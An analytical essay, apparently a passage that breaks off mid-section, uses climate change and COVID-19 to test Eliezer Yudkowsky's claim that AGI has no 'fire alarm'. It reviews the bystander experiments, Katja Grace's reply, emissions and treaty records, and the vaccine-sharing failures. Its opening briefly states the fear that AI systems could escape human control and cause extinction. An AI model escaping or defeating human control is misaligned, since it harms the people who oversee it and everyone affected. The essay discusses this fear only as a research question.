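# Climate Change and COVID-19 as Cases of Recognized Risk Without Coordinated Response

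## The claim that AI lacks a fire alarm, and how the two cases test it

Governments recognized the dangers of climate change and COVID-19 but failed to coordinate a response that matched their scale. Scientists agreed about climate change decades ago, and every government could see that COVID-19 was killing millions of people. Both cases are now used as evidence in a debate about artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that AI systems will surpass human abilities in every domain and escape human control, with consequences as severe as extinction. Some of them attribute the world's slow response to the lack of a "fire alarm", an event that makes the danger obvious to everyone at once. If only a fire alarm is missing, governments should have responded better to dangers that already had one.

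### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version of this explanation in 2017. He argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at nearly any intellectual task.

Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing bell, and Yudkowsky could not recall one alarm that had accompanied an actual fire. Yet people who sit uneasily watching smoke will leave when the bell rings. If they were only weighing the probability of a fire, they would do the reverse. Yudkowsky concluded that they hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that they mistake this fear for doubt about the fire. A bell removes the fear because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so nobody loses face by walking out.

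Then he turned to AI. People who think AGI is far off often propose to start preparing once it is near, and that plan needs a sign that everyone will recognize. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect none:

- Inventors misjudge even their own inventions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People outside the leading project know less than Wright and Fermi did.
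- Every milestone has a deflating reading. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess yields to narrow methods more easily than they had thought. Somebody can say the same about the next milestone.
- Prominent AI scientists had published their own criteria for believing that AGI is close, such as personally seeing how to build it with current tools. Those criteria come true only when AGI has all but arrived.

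Katja Grace (2021), an AI Impacts researcher who went on to criticize the argument, restates its conclusion as a prediction that no future AI development will make it common knowledge that alarm about AGI is acceptable rather than embarrassing.

Yudkowsky also offered a way to tell embarrassment from real uncertainty. A person who puts the chance of AGI within some number of years at 50%, and feels that this is too uncertain to act on, imagines that everyone else on Earth gives the same 50% and agrees on the right policy for that level of risk. If acting then feels easy, uncertainty about timing was not the real reason for the hesitation.

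The prediction about signs could be right even if the diagnosis of inaction is wrong, and vice versa. Climate change and COVID-19 are no evidence either way on whether clear signs will precede AGI, but they do bear on the diagnosis because they show what governments do once a danger is hard to deny.

### Mutual knowledge, common knowledge and warning shots

The diagnosis depends on the difference between *mutual knowledge* and *common knowledge*. Suppose a town council writes privately to each household on a street that the bus route will close unless thirty residents attend a hearing. The residents now have mutual knowledge of the threat. Everyone knows about it but may not know that the others know, and a resident who goes to the hearing might end up there alone. If a councillor instead announces the threat at a street party, each resident hears it, sees the neighbours hear it, and knows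 that the neighbours saw this too. The threat is then common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Going to the hearing no longer looks odd, but it still takes an evening, and a resident who expects forty neighbours to attend may well stay at home.

A *warning shot* is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger of the same kind. A small electrical fire in one flat is a warning shot about the wiring of the whole block. It works as a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense only if all the residents hear of it, know that the others have heard, and stop treating talk of rewiring as fussing. Although COVID-19 was itself a catastrophe, it was also a warning shot for deadlier pandemics.

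### The smoke-filled room

The experimental support for Yudkowsky's diagnosis comes from social psychology. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had people fill in a questionnaire while white smoke drifted into the room through a vent. Some participants sat alone, and others sat with two actors told to stay calm and ignore the smoke. The rest sat in groups of three genuine participants.

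Of the people sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two passive actors. The groups of three genuine participants are the most informative because they included no actors. If each member had behaved like a person alone, the chance of at least one report per group would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. In fact, someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups, or 38%, a figure the post *Bystander Apathy* also gives. Only three of the 24 people across all eight groups reported it, and only one of them did so in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

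Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap between 98% and 38% is wide. Yudkowsky wrote that he had read replications and variations of the research and expected the finding to hold up despite psychology's replication crisis, though he still treated it as provisional.

It is less clear why people sat still. Yudkowsky thinks each person tried to look calm while checking the others, who were doing the same. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. But the participants who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a truth gas meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people. Their accounts fit a simpler explanation, which Grace says Latané and Darley preferred, that calm company changes how people interpret an ambiguous sign, whether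 or not they worry about their image. A psychology textbook hosted by CNM, a community college in New Mexico, likewise separates noticing an emergency from interpreting it, and a person can fail at either step.

A companion experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), complicates the picture further. Participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room. Some believed that they alone could hear it, others that one or four other people were listening too. Those who thought others were listening responded more slowly. According to a later summary by Darley and Latané, which Grace quotes, people who believed they were alone reacted on average in less than a third of the time. Participants and the supposed listeners could not see each other, so participants had little reason to feel embarrassed and no calm faces to misread.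 Darley and Latané attributed the delay to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less of a duty to act because others could. *Bystander Apathy* counts this among the two main causes of inaction in groups and describes it as everyone hoping that somebody else will act first.

I think this matters more for climate change and pandemics than the smoke does. An alarm can relieve embarrassment and correct a mistaken reading of other people's calm, but it is much less clear that it removes the hope that someone else will bear the burden. A related but more calculated behavior among governments is *free-riding*, which means benefiting from others' efforts while leaving the burden to them.

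### Grace's reply

Grace agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but rejects its account of alarms. She first objects that real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang as well, and the people sitting with actors still stayed in their seats. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly once someone in a warden's vest gave the order. She also cites the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, where ten people died, all in the restaurant, and witnesses described diners who wanted to finish their meals.

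This evidence is thin, and Grace acknowledges many of its limits. The researchers never wrote up the rerun, and the companions in the footage were actors. She does not know how well supported the usual explanation of the Woolworths deaths is, and the alarm there may have come too late. None of her examples compares similar groups with and without an alarm. The examples show that an alarm does not guarantee action, but they leave open how much alarms help on average.

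When alarms do work, Grace suspects that the reasons are mostly mundane. They wake people who are asleep, make a noise that nobody wants to sit through, and give a cautious person something to point to besides a private hunch. In schools and dormitories they are also backed by authority, since a student who stays inside will have to deal with the university police. She notes that somebody decided in advance what the alarm would mean and what everyone would have to do. A dormitory alarm therefore comes with an exit, a rule and an enforcer, while a report on rising temperatures comes with none of these.

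Her other objection is that people act on risks without any alarm. Concern usually grows gradually, as evidence builds up and a few people speak early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. Her examples include climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA (early genetic engineering, which scientists debated at the Asilomar conference), nuclear weapons and COVID-19. She knows of no single moment that made worry about climate change respectable. She adds that attitudes to climate change and COVID-19 became signs of political allegiance, so some people felt embarrassed to show fear and others felt embarrassed not to. The bombing of Hiroshima seems to her a natural moment for the whole world to take a danger seriously together. But it was unclear what the equivalent of evacuating would have been, and the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

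I find this persuasive as an account of how concern spreads, but it doesn't fully answer the question of coordination, because Grace counts worry, individual precautions and national measures alongside joint action. A commenter on the essay made roughly this point, writing that natural fire alarms may well be rare, and that this may be exactly the problem, because nothing then establishes common knowledge. The commenter saw very little evidence of people coordinating well ahead of a risk without such a mechanism. They gave the international response to COVID-19 as the most obvious counterexample, and also listed the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters and global warming, which was still under way. Another commenter wanted to use the comparison with climate change because most people have no experience of a machine far more intelligent than they are, and a slowly building climate disaster is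 the closest thing they already have in mind.

The first reader took COVID-19 and global warming as evidence of what happens when common knowledge is missing, but the two cases also allow the opposite reading. By the middle of 2020, almost every government must have known about the pandemic and known that other governments knew. If their joint response was still weak, something besides common knowledge was missing.

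### From recognition to joint action

Choosing between these readings requires a standard for success. A *coordinated response* here means commitments that the main actors make jointly and keep, and that match the size of the risk. The main actors are those who could defeat the effort by staying out, such as the largest emitters of greenhouse gases. A government that closes its own borders does not meet this standard, because it is acting alone. Neither does a treaty that demands nothing new, even if every country honours it, or an ambitious treaty that its members ignore.

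Between a danger and a response of that kind lie at least five steps:

1. The main actors recognize that the danger is real and serious.
2. Their recognition becomes common knowledge, so that none of them fears standing alone or looking foolish.
3. Acting is in each party's interest, given what it expects the others to do.
4. The parties divide the costs in a way that enough of them accept.
5. Governments keep to the bargain when the costs fall due and public attention has moved elsewhere.

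The order of the steps is a simplification. The fourth can repair the third, for example, when a generous division of costs makes joining worthwhile for a country that would otherwise hold back. An alarm helps mainly with the first two steps. The other three hardly arise in the smoke-filled room, because reporting smoke takes a minute, protects the person who does it, and works even if nobody else acts. By contrast, a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and shares the benefit with the whole world.

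If common knowledge were the only missing step, hazards that are common knowledge should be met with joint action. If they are not, the failure lies in a later step. Common knowledge would then be insufficient, and an unmistakable AI alarm would not be enough by itself. Common knowledge could still be necessary, since an agreement might need all five steps.

Yudkowsky may not hold the claim in its strong form. He came close when he wrote that if the timing of AGI and the right reaction to it ever became common knowledge, the work would probably no longer be neglected. But in the same essay he proposed a "law of continued failure": a system that fails massively and obviously will not start doing things right the next time it is prompted, because a system competent enough to correct course would mostly have avoided the mistake. On that view, one should expect a weak response to a clear danger.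 The claim under test better fits people who hope that a sufficiently clear event would lead to the right response.

The test also depends on the premise that both hazards were common knowledge. Agreement among climate scientists does not mean that citizens know how worried their neighbours are, though surveys of what people think others believe can check this. The existence of COVID-19 was about as public as a fact can be, but Grace doubts that there was ever near-universal agreement on how much caution it called for. Climate change has the longer record, since governments have had more than three decades to act on what scientists told them.

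## Climate change: scientific agreement since 1990 and the emissions that followed

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, published its first assessment in 1990. Since then, governments have negotiated a framework convention, two treaties under it and many summit decisions. Over the same period, yearly carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from fossil fuels have grown by about two thirds.

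### What governments knew when they signed

In its first assessment, in 1990, the IPCC was certain that human emissions were raising the concentration of greenhouse gases, and it projected warming as a result. It did not expect to detect that extra warming unequivocally in observations for a decade or more. By 1995 it reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2001 it said greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years, meaning a chance above 66%. It raised its confidence in a human cause to more than 90% in 2007 and more than 95% in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal" instead of giving a probability.

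The table below pairs each agreement with the latest IPCC finding that negotiators had at the time. The emissions figures are approximate because researchers revise the historical series every year.

| Year | What governments agreed | Latest IPCC finding | Fossil CO2 that year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | To start negotiating a climate convention | Human emissions are raising greenhouse gas concentrations | 23 |
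| 1992 | Framework convention: prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, with a non-binding aim for industrialised countries to return to 1990 levels | The same | 23 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol: binding targets for industrialised countries, about 5% below 1990 levels on average by 2008–2012 | "Discernible human influence" (1995) | 24 |
| 2009 | Copenhagen Accord: a 2°C goal and voluntary pledges | Human cause more than 90% likely (2007) | 32 |
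| 2015 | Paris Agreement: well below 2°C, with pledges from every country | Human cause more than 95% likely (2013) | 35 |
| 2023 | Dubai: a "transition away" from fossil fuels in energy systems | Human influence "unequivocal" (2021) | 38 |

In 2021, the year of the "unequivocal" finding, fossil emissions were about 37 billion tonnes.

Governments cannot easily claim they missed these findings. Their delegates approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, in one another's presence, before the panel publishes it, which makes the findings close to common knowledge among governments. They also acted on the early findings, at least formally. Every country joined the 1992 convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the treaty, and AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reports that the US Senate ratified it unanimously.

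How long the world has failed to act on the recognized danger of climate change depends on how much certainty counts as recognition. In 2001, scientists judged it "likely" that humans had caused most of the recent warming, just before the steepest decade of growth in fossil emissions on record. Their confidence reached 90% in 2007, and emissions have grown by about a fifth since then.

Kyoto is the only agreement in the table that set binding limits on any country's emissions, and most of the later growth came from countries it did not bind. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Months before the conference, the US Senate had resolved 95 to 0 to reject any treaty that bound industrialised countries without also binding developing ones. China, which became the largest emitter about a decade later, had no target. Canada was on course to far exceed its target when it announced in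 2011 that it would withdraw, which hurt its reputation but brought no other penalty.

At Copenhagen, negotiators tried to bring the large emitters into a single agreement. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed to a short accord on the last day. Several smaller countries objected, and the conference took note of the text instead of adopting it. Governments then submitted pledges they had written themselves. Six years later, in Paris, negotiators built a treaty around that method, giving up binding targets to win nearly universal membership.

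### How the Paris Agreement works

Under the Paris Agreement, each country decides for itself how far to cut its emissions and submits this as a *nationally determined contribution* (NDC), usually called a pledge. Every five years it must submit a new pledge, which should go further than the last. In between, it reports on its emissions and progress, and outside experts check the reports. All the parties also carry out a *global stocktake* every five years, comparing their combined effort with the temperature goals. The first ended in Dubai in 2023, and the next falls in 2028, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

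Under the Paris Agreement, countries have a legal duty to submit a pledge and to report, but not to achieve what they pledged, and they face no penalty for missing it. This is why The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) can call the agreement legally binding while AP calls the pledges voluntary, and both are right. The treaty has a compliance committee, but its role is explicitly "non-punitive". Negotiators relied on publicity instead, hoping that laggards would feel embarrassed and that everyone would promise more after watching others do so.

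The results so far are poor. Anderson (2025) reported in *World on Track for 2.8°C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable* that only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced a 2035 target by the 30 September 2025 deadline, although those 60 accounted for about 63% of global emissions. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) judged at the time that seven members of the G20, the group of major economies, would probably meet their 2030 targets with existing policies and that nine would fall short.

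Countries can meet their emissions pledges with little additional effort. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, points out that the countries on track have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce anyway. A government can avoid the embarrassment of missing a target by promising less.

### Emissions in 2025 and 2026

UNEP compares the pledges with the temperature goals every year. Its Emissions Gap Report for 2026, published on 21 October, estimates that the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent (GtCO2e) in 2025. This unit converts methane and other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. The total was 0.1 billion tonnes lower than in 2024, but the estimate could be off by 5.5 billion tonnes in either direction, according to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026). Fossil CO2 emissions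 kept rising, but land-use emissions fell enough to offset the rise, partly because wildfires released less than in 2024.

Current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100 and more afterwards, according to the UN report covered in the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If countries fully meet their pledges and keep up a similar effort afterwards, warming reaches 2.6°C. If they also meet their net-zero targets, many of which are decades away, it reaches about 2.1°C.

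Projected warming under countries' pledges has risen in a year. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming if the pledges were fully met. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report, attributes the increase to the US exit from the Paris Agreement and upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

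UNEP has also given up on holding warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot (a temporary rise above the limit). It now measures the gap against a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100. The table shows how far the pledges fall short of that path.

| Cut relative to 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the lowest-overshoot path | 18% | 45% |
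| Pledged, if countries deliver in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Countries have promised between a quarter and a third of the cut needed by 2035. The shortfall that year is 16 GtCO2e, more than a quarter of global emissions in 2025. UNEP's summary, reposted as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), also gives a shortfall of 25 GtCO2e against the older path, on which deep cuts would have begun in 2020. The 16 GtCO2e figure is smaller only because the newer path allows more emissions in 2035.

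Similarly, the gap between what countries pledge and what their policies will deliver narrowed in 2026, largely because UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculation with current American policies.

Even the more lenient path requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century, roughly eight years of emissions at the 2024 rate. Each year, new removal technologies, not counting tree planting, offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

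The Global Carbon Project, a research network, tracks only CO2, so its totals are smaller than UNEP's. In November it projected fossil emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, down 0.4%. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles met two thirds of the growth in energy demand. Oil emissions fell by 1.9%, probably a short-term response to the energy shock from the war between the United States and Iran. Coal emissions rose by 0.6%.

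Total CO2 emissions nevertheless rose from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes because land-use emissions rose to 5.1 billion. Since fossil emissions fell by less than 0.2 billion tonnes, these figures imply that land-use emissions rose by more than half a billion. El Niño brought drier conditions to Southeast Asia, where forests degraded and peat burned in fires almost always started by people.

A war and a dry season explain much of both movements, so the 2026 data are weak evidence about policy in either direction. Glen Peters, one of the researchers, said that a one-year drop is not a peak unless structural change causes it. At the current rate, the world will use up the remaining 150 billion tonnes of the carbon budget for 1.5°C in less than four years.

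### The summit in Antalya

The parties to the 1992 convention meet every year at a "conference of the parties", or COP. The Dubai decision of 2023 was the first COP text to signal a move away from fossil fuels, 31 years after governments adopted the convention. More than 80 countries tried to strengthen it at COP30 in Brazil in 2025, but some oil producers were reportedly strongly opposed (Bardsley, 2025, *Final deal at Cop30 stops short of commitment*). The Brazilian presidency left the subject out of the final text and announced a separate, voluntary road map, which just under half of the participating nations backed.

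A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, governments could not agree to repeat what they had said in Dubai. Turkey, which held the presidency, and Australia, which led the negotiations, proposed a "cover decision", an overarching political statement to accompany the technical ones, and called it the Antalya Pact. The final draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and acknowledged that the world would overshoot it. It included targets to raise electricity's share of final energy use to 35% by 2035 and to expand carbon capture, which traps CO2 from power plants and factories, to billions of tonnes. It did not mention coal, oil or gas, and referred only indirectly to the Dubai decision.

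COP31 closed on Sunday 22 November, two days late, without adopting the proposed pact. The European Union refused to endorse it, as did the Marshall Islands, Panama, Vanuatu and Belize, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*, and allAfrica adds the United Kingdom. Darragh O'Brien, the Irish minister who spoke for the EU, said that "some oil states" had hijacked the summit. On the other side, Mohammad Ayoub of Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, argued that no solution should be ruled out and that countries should choose according to their circumstances.

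It is less clear who was responsible than O'Brien's remark suggests. Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions, and that the EU had then raised objections over trade provisions. The presidency had reason to spread the blame, since the summit failed under its chairmanship. According to Down To Earth, the EU's declaration objected to the emphasis on carbon capture as well as the missing words, because that emphasis might create the impression that such technology could replace emissions cuts.

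The parties also disagreed about finance. At COP30 countries had agreed to triple the finance that helps poorer countries adapt to climate damage, but in Antalya they could not settle the baseline, so the amount to be tripled is undefined. Ghana's minister Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, speaking for the African negotiators, said that a commitment without a baseline "cannot be called finance", according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*.

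COP decisions need consensus because the parties have never agreed on a voting rule, so any of nearly 200 countries can block a text. Oil producers could therefore keep fossil fuels out of the draft. The EU and its allies could not force the words back in, but they could make the whole text fail, and they did. All countries have the same veto in law, but a deadlock hurts some more than others. When talks fail, the existing rules stay in place, and they don't require any country to cut oil production. A government satisfied with those rules loses little, while the Marshall Islands, a nation of low-lying atolls, gets none of the changes it wanted.

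Governments still agreed on 36 agenda items. They extended a work programme on a "just transition" for workers and communities, adopted guidance for international carbon markets, moved the Adaptation Fund fully under the Paris Agreement, and approved further work on indicators of how well countries are preparing for climate damage. These decisions keep the international climate process going, but the parties failed to extend the Mitigation Work Programme, their forum for speeding up emission cuts, and left it for further talks.

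### The American withdrawals

The United States has emitted nearly a quarter of all the CO2 released by burning coal, oil and gas since 1850, and it is now the second-largest emitter after China. It has left the Paris Agreement and has given notice that it will leave the agreement's parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change.

The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the formal notification to the treaty's members. The United States had also left the agreement under the first Trump administration and rejoined in 2021. It remains a party to the 1992 convention until 27 February 2027, one year after its notice of withdrawal, according to the corresponding United Nations notification, *United States of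 America* (2026). No country had previously announced a withdrawal from the convention.

Leaving the convention will make it harder to return to the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention can join it (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). Presidents Obama and Biden also relied on the convention to justify joining the agreement without a new Senate vote. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would allow a future president to rejoin the convention.

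Nearly every other country has stayed in the Paris Agreement, including Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, is ideologically close to Trump. This can be read as a sign of the agreement's strength, but it may also show how little the agreement requires, since a government that wants to do less can stay in and submit a weak pledge. UNEP suspects that some have done so. American resistance appears to have weakened commitments elsewhere, according to *UNEP says emissions must nearly halve by 2035 to limit global warming* (2026), a bdnews24 news report.

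The withdrawals also make climate change a less clear test of what follows recognition. Trump has called climate change a hoax, so the United States, one of the main actors, no longer officially accepts that the danger is serious, and part of the present failure lies at the first of the five steps. But denial cannot explain the whole record. The Senate opposed a Kyoto-style treaty in 1997, five years after the United States formally recognized the danger by ratifying the convention. Emissions also grew under American presidents who took the danger seriously, and in countries whose governments never denied it.

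### How much of the progress comes from the treaties

There has been more progress since 2015 than the results of the summits suggest. When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to Dawn. UNEP's projection of warming under current policies has since fallen by about 1°C. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago. In the first half of 2025, renewables overtook coal as the world's largest source of electricity. Total CO2 emissions have grown by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. According to UNEP, 63 countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions over the past decade, but 124 increased theirs. Corinne Le Quéré, who led a new analysis for the Global Carbon Project, notes that countries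 on every continent are cutting emissions while their economies grow.

Some of the fall in projected warming is an artefact of method. UNEP's projection under current policies dropped from 3.1°C in its 2024 report to 2.8°C in its 2025 report. According to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, a change of method accounted for a third of that drop. The projection did not improve in 2026. But most of the 1°C fall is probably real, because independent data also show slower growth in emissions.

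*By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering warming projections and spurring renewable energy. UNEP is part of the system it is judging, but the claim is plausible. A shared temperature goal gave governments something to measure their plans against, and net-zero pledges, which follow from that goal, now cover about 70% of global emissions. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and governments might have passed fewer of them without regular summits at which they had to present a plan.

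Several facts point towards technology and national interest instead. Solar panels became cheap largely because Germany subsidised demand from 2000 onwards and China then built factories at very large scale, and both efforts began before the Paris Agreement. China accounts for half of the emissions now avoided worldwide through renewables and electric vehicles, and it has strong industrial reasons to build and sell this equipment. American emissions also seem to follow fuel prices more closely than treaty membership. US coal emissions spiked in 2025, when gas was expensive and the weather cold, and the Global Carbon Project projects that total US fossil emissions will fall by 1.3% in 2026, the year the country left the agreement. Two years are too few to prove much, but they show that membership only weakly constrains emissions from one year to the next.

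Cheaper technology and national policy probably explain most of the improvement, and the treaties a smaller part. The division is uncertain because nobody can observe a world without the treaties, and because the two explanations overlap, since early subsidies owed something to the climate politics around Kyoto. Cheap solar power changes the third of the five steps, the one about self-interest, because a country that saves money by replacing coal will do so whatever its neighbours do. This is real progress, but only a small part of it is a coordinated response.

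The difference is visible where cutting emissions still means giving up income. The UN-backed Production Gap Report, which Anderson cites, finds that governments together plan to produce more than twice as much coal, oil and gas in 2030 as would be consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, said in 2025 that countries were stepping up renewables and energy efficiency, but that she saw nobody reducing oil production.

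## COVID-19: the emergency response and the unfinished pandemic treaty

Climate change is slow enough that a government can leave the expensive part of addressing it to its successors, but COVID-19 filled hospitals within weeks of reaching a country. By April 2020, every government knew the others faced the same emergency. Most took drastic measures at home but cooperated much less with one another. In December 2021 they agreed to negotiate a treaty to improve the response to the next pandemic, but as of November 2026 it is not yet open for signature.

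### The alarm of 30 January 2020

The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, can formally warn of an epidemic by declaring a "public health emergency of international concern". This power comes from the International Health Regulations, binding rules that governments rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency for the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020, when WHO knew of fewer than 8,000 confirmed cases, including about a hundred outside China, where no deaths had been reported.

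The declaration was early and public, and WHO advised governments to find cases, isolate patients and trace their contacts. It recommended against travel restrictions, but dozens of governments imposed them on travel from China anyway, including the United States on 2 February. Far fewer used the time to prepare hospitals or expand testing. South Korea approved a commercial test on 4 February and could test more than 10,000 people a day about a month later. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out a faulty test kit, and laboratories could test few people until March. Italy sealed off eleven towns in late February and locked down the whole country on 9 March. An independent panel led by former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark later described February 2020 as a lost month in which too many governments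 had waited to see what would happen.

On 11 March, with about 118,000 cases in 114 countries, Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic and complained of "alarming levels of inaction". The word had no legal effect, because the regulations contained no alert higher than the one issued in January. Even so, Spain, France, Britain and India all went into lockdown within about two weeks, though few of them had acted on that scale after the January alarm. They may have reacted to the word, to the pictures from Italian hospitals or to their own rising case numbers, and the timing does not show how much each mattered.

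This delay gives Yudkowsky's diagnosis some support. Closing a whole country looked extreme in early February but reasonable by late March, after Italy had done it, so governments may have hesitated partly because they feared being seen to overreact. But this hesitation lasted only weeks, and the worst failures of cooperation came later.

WHO later estimated that 14.9 million more people (range 13.3 to 16.6 million) died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. Governments had reported 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths over the same period. WHO's estimate also includes people who died of other causes because overloaded health systems could not treat them.

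### Strong measures at home, weak ones together

By early April 2020, governments had told about half the world's population to stay at home. They accepted enormous economic losses to do so, and hardly any waited for an international agreement.

Vaccines also came quickly. Chinese scientists put the virus's genome in a public database in early January 2020. David Reddy, who heads the drug industry's international federation, credits that release with part of the speed, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), an NPR report whose headline wrongly says the treaty has been signed. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months after the genome's release. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years.

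Cooperation over supplies was much weaker. By late April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks, ventilators and other medical goods. When Italy asked for masks through the EU's emergency system, no other member state sent any at first, and France and Germany were restricting their own supplies.

Governments did the same with vaccines through advance purchases. Nobody knew in mid-2020 which vaccines would work, so governments that could afford it ordered from several makers at once. Canada reserved enough to vaccinate its population several times over. This was sensible insurance for each country, but together the orders meant that poorer countries had to wait longer for doses. By mid-November 2020, rich countries with 14% of the world's people accounted for about half of the doses governments had reserved.

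COVAX was the main attempt to prevent unequal access to vaccines. WHO and two vaccine partnerships, Gavi and CEPI, set it up in 2020 as a common purchasing pool. Countries would share the risk that some vaccines failed, and each would get enough for 20% of its people before any country got more. Rich governments gave money to the pool, and many joined it, but they also signed their own contracts with the manufacturers. COVAX got its money later than these governments did and had to wait for doses. In spring 2021, India faced a deadly wave of infections and held back exports from the Serum Institute, COVAX's largest supplier. Rich countries later donated surplus doses, often at short notice and close to their expiry date.

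COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not ship its billionth until mid-January 2022. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose, compared with about three quarters in rich countries. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines would have prevented about 45% more deaths in low-income countries during the first year of vaccination if each country had met the goal of vaccinating 20% of its population.

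COVAX still did more than earlier efforts. Its first shipment reached Ghana less than three months after the first vaccinations in Britain, and it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, no comparable pool existed and rich countries bought nearly all the early vaccine. But governments built a joint system in 2020 and then undercut it with their own orders. They were fully aware of the danger, but each had a strong reason to protect its own people first, so the failure falls at the third of the five steps, the one about self-interest.

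### The new rules of 2024 and 2025

At a special session of the World Health Assembly on 1 December 2021, WHO's members agreed to negotiate a new pandemic treaty by May 2024, but they missed that deadline. At the 2024 assembly they instead adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations, which created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. They could easily cover many countries because they apply to any country that does not object in time, whereas a treaty applies only to countries that ratify it.

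The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy, Poland, Slovakia, Israel and Iran. The United States did not take part. Governments reached agreement by leaving their hardest dispute, over who shares pathogens and who gets the resulting vaccines, to an annex they would negotiate later.

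The agreement is legally binding, as WHO emphasises, but much of it leaves governments wide discretion, and a government that breaks its promises faces no penalty. Governments promise to plan for outbreaks, watch for new diseases, protect health workers and help spread vaccine manufacturing to more regions. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and references to national law soften many of these duties. Companies transfer technology only on terms they agree to. Governments can still restrict exports in an emergency, although they recognise that such restrictions should be proportionate and temporary.

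Article 22 of the treaty rules out WHO power over national policy, which some opponents feared. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, quotes the clause that denies WHO any power to impose vaccination mandates or lockdowns.

Article 12 contains the most concrete promise. In a pandemic emergency, each "participating manufacturer" is to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they are produced. It is to donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. This would address what went wrong in 2021 by giving WHO a claim on doses before rich governments could buy them all. But negotiators left the definition of a participating manufacturer to the annex, so the promise does not yet apply to any manufacturer.

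### The bargain in the annex

The unfinished part is the *PABS annex*, short for pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The intended exchange has roughly these stages:

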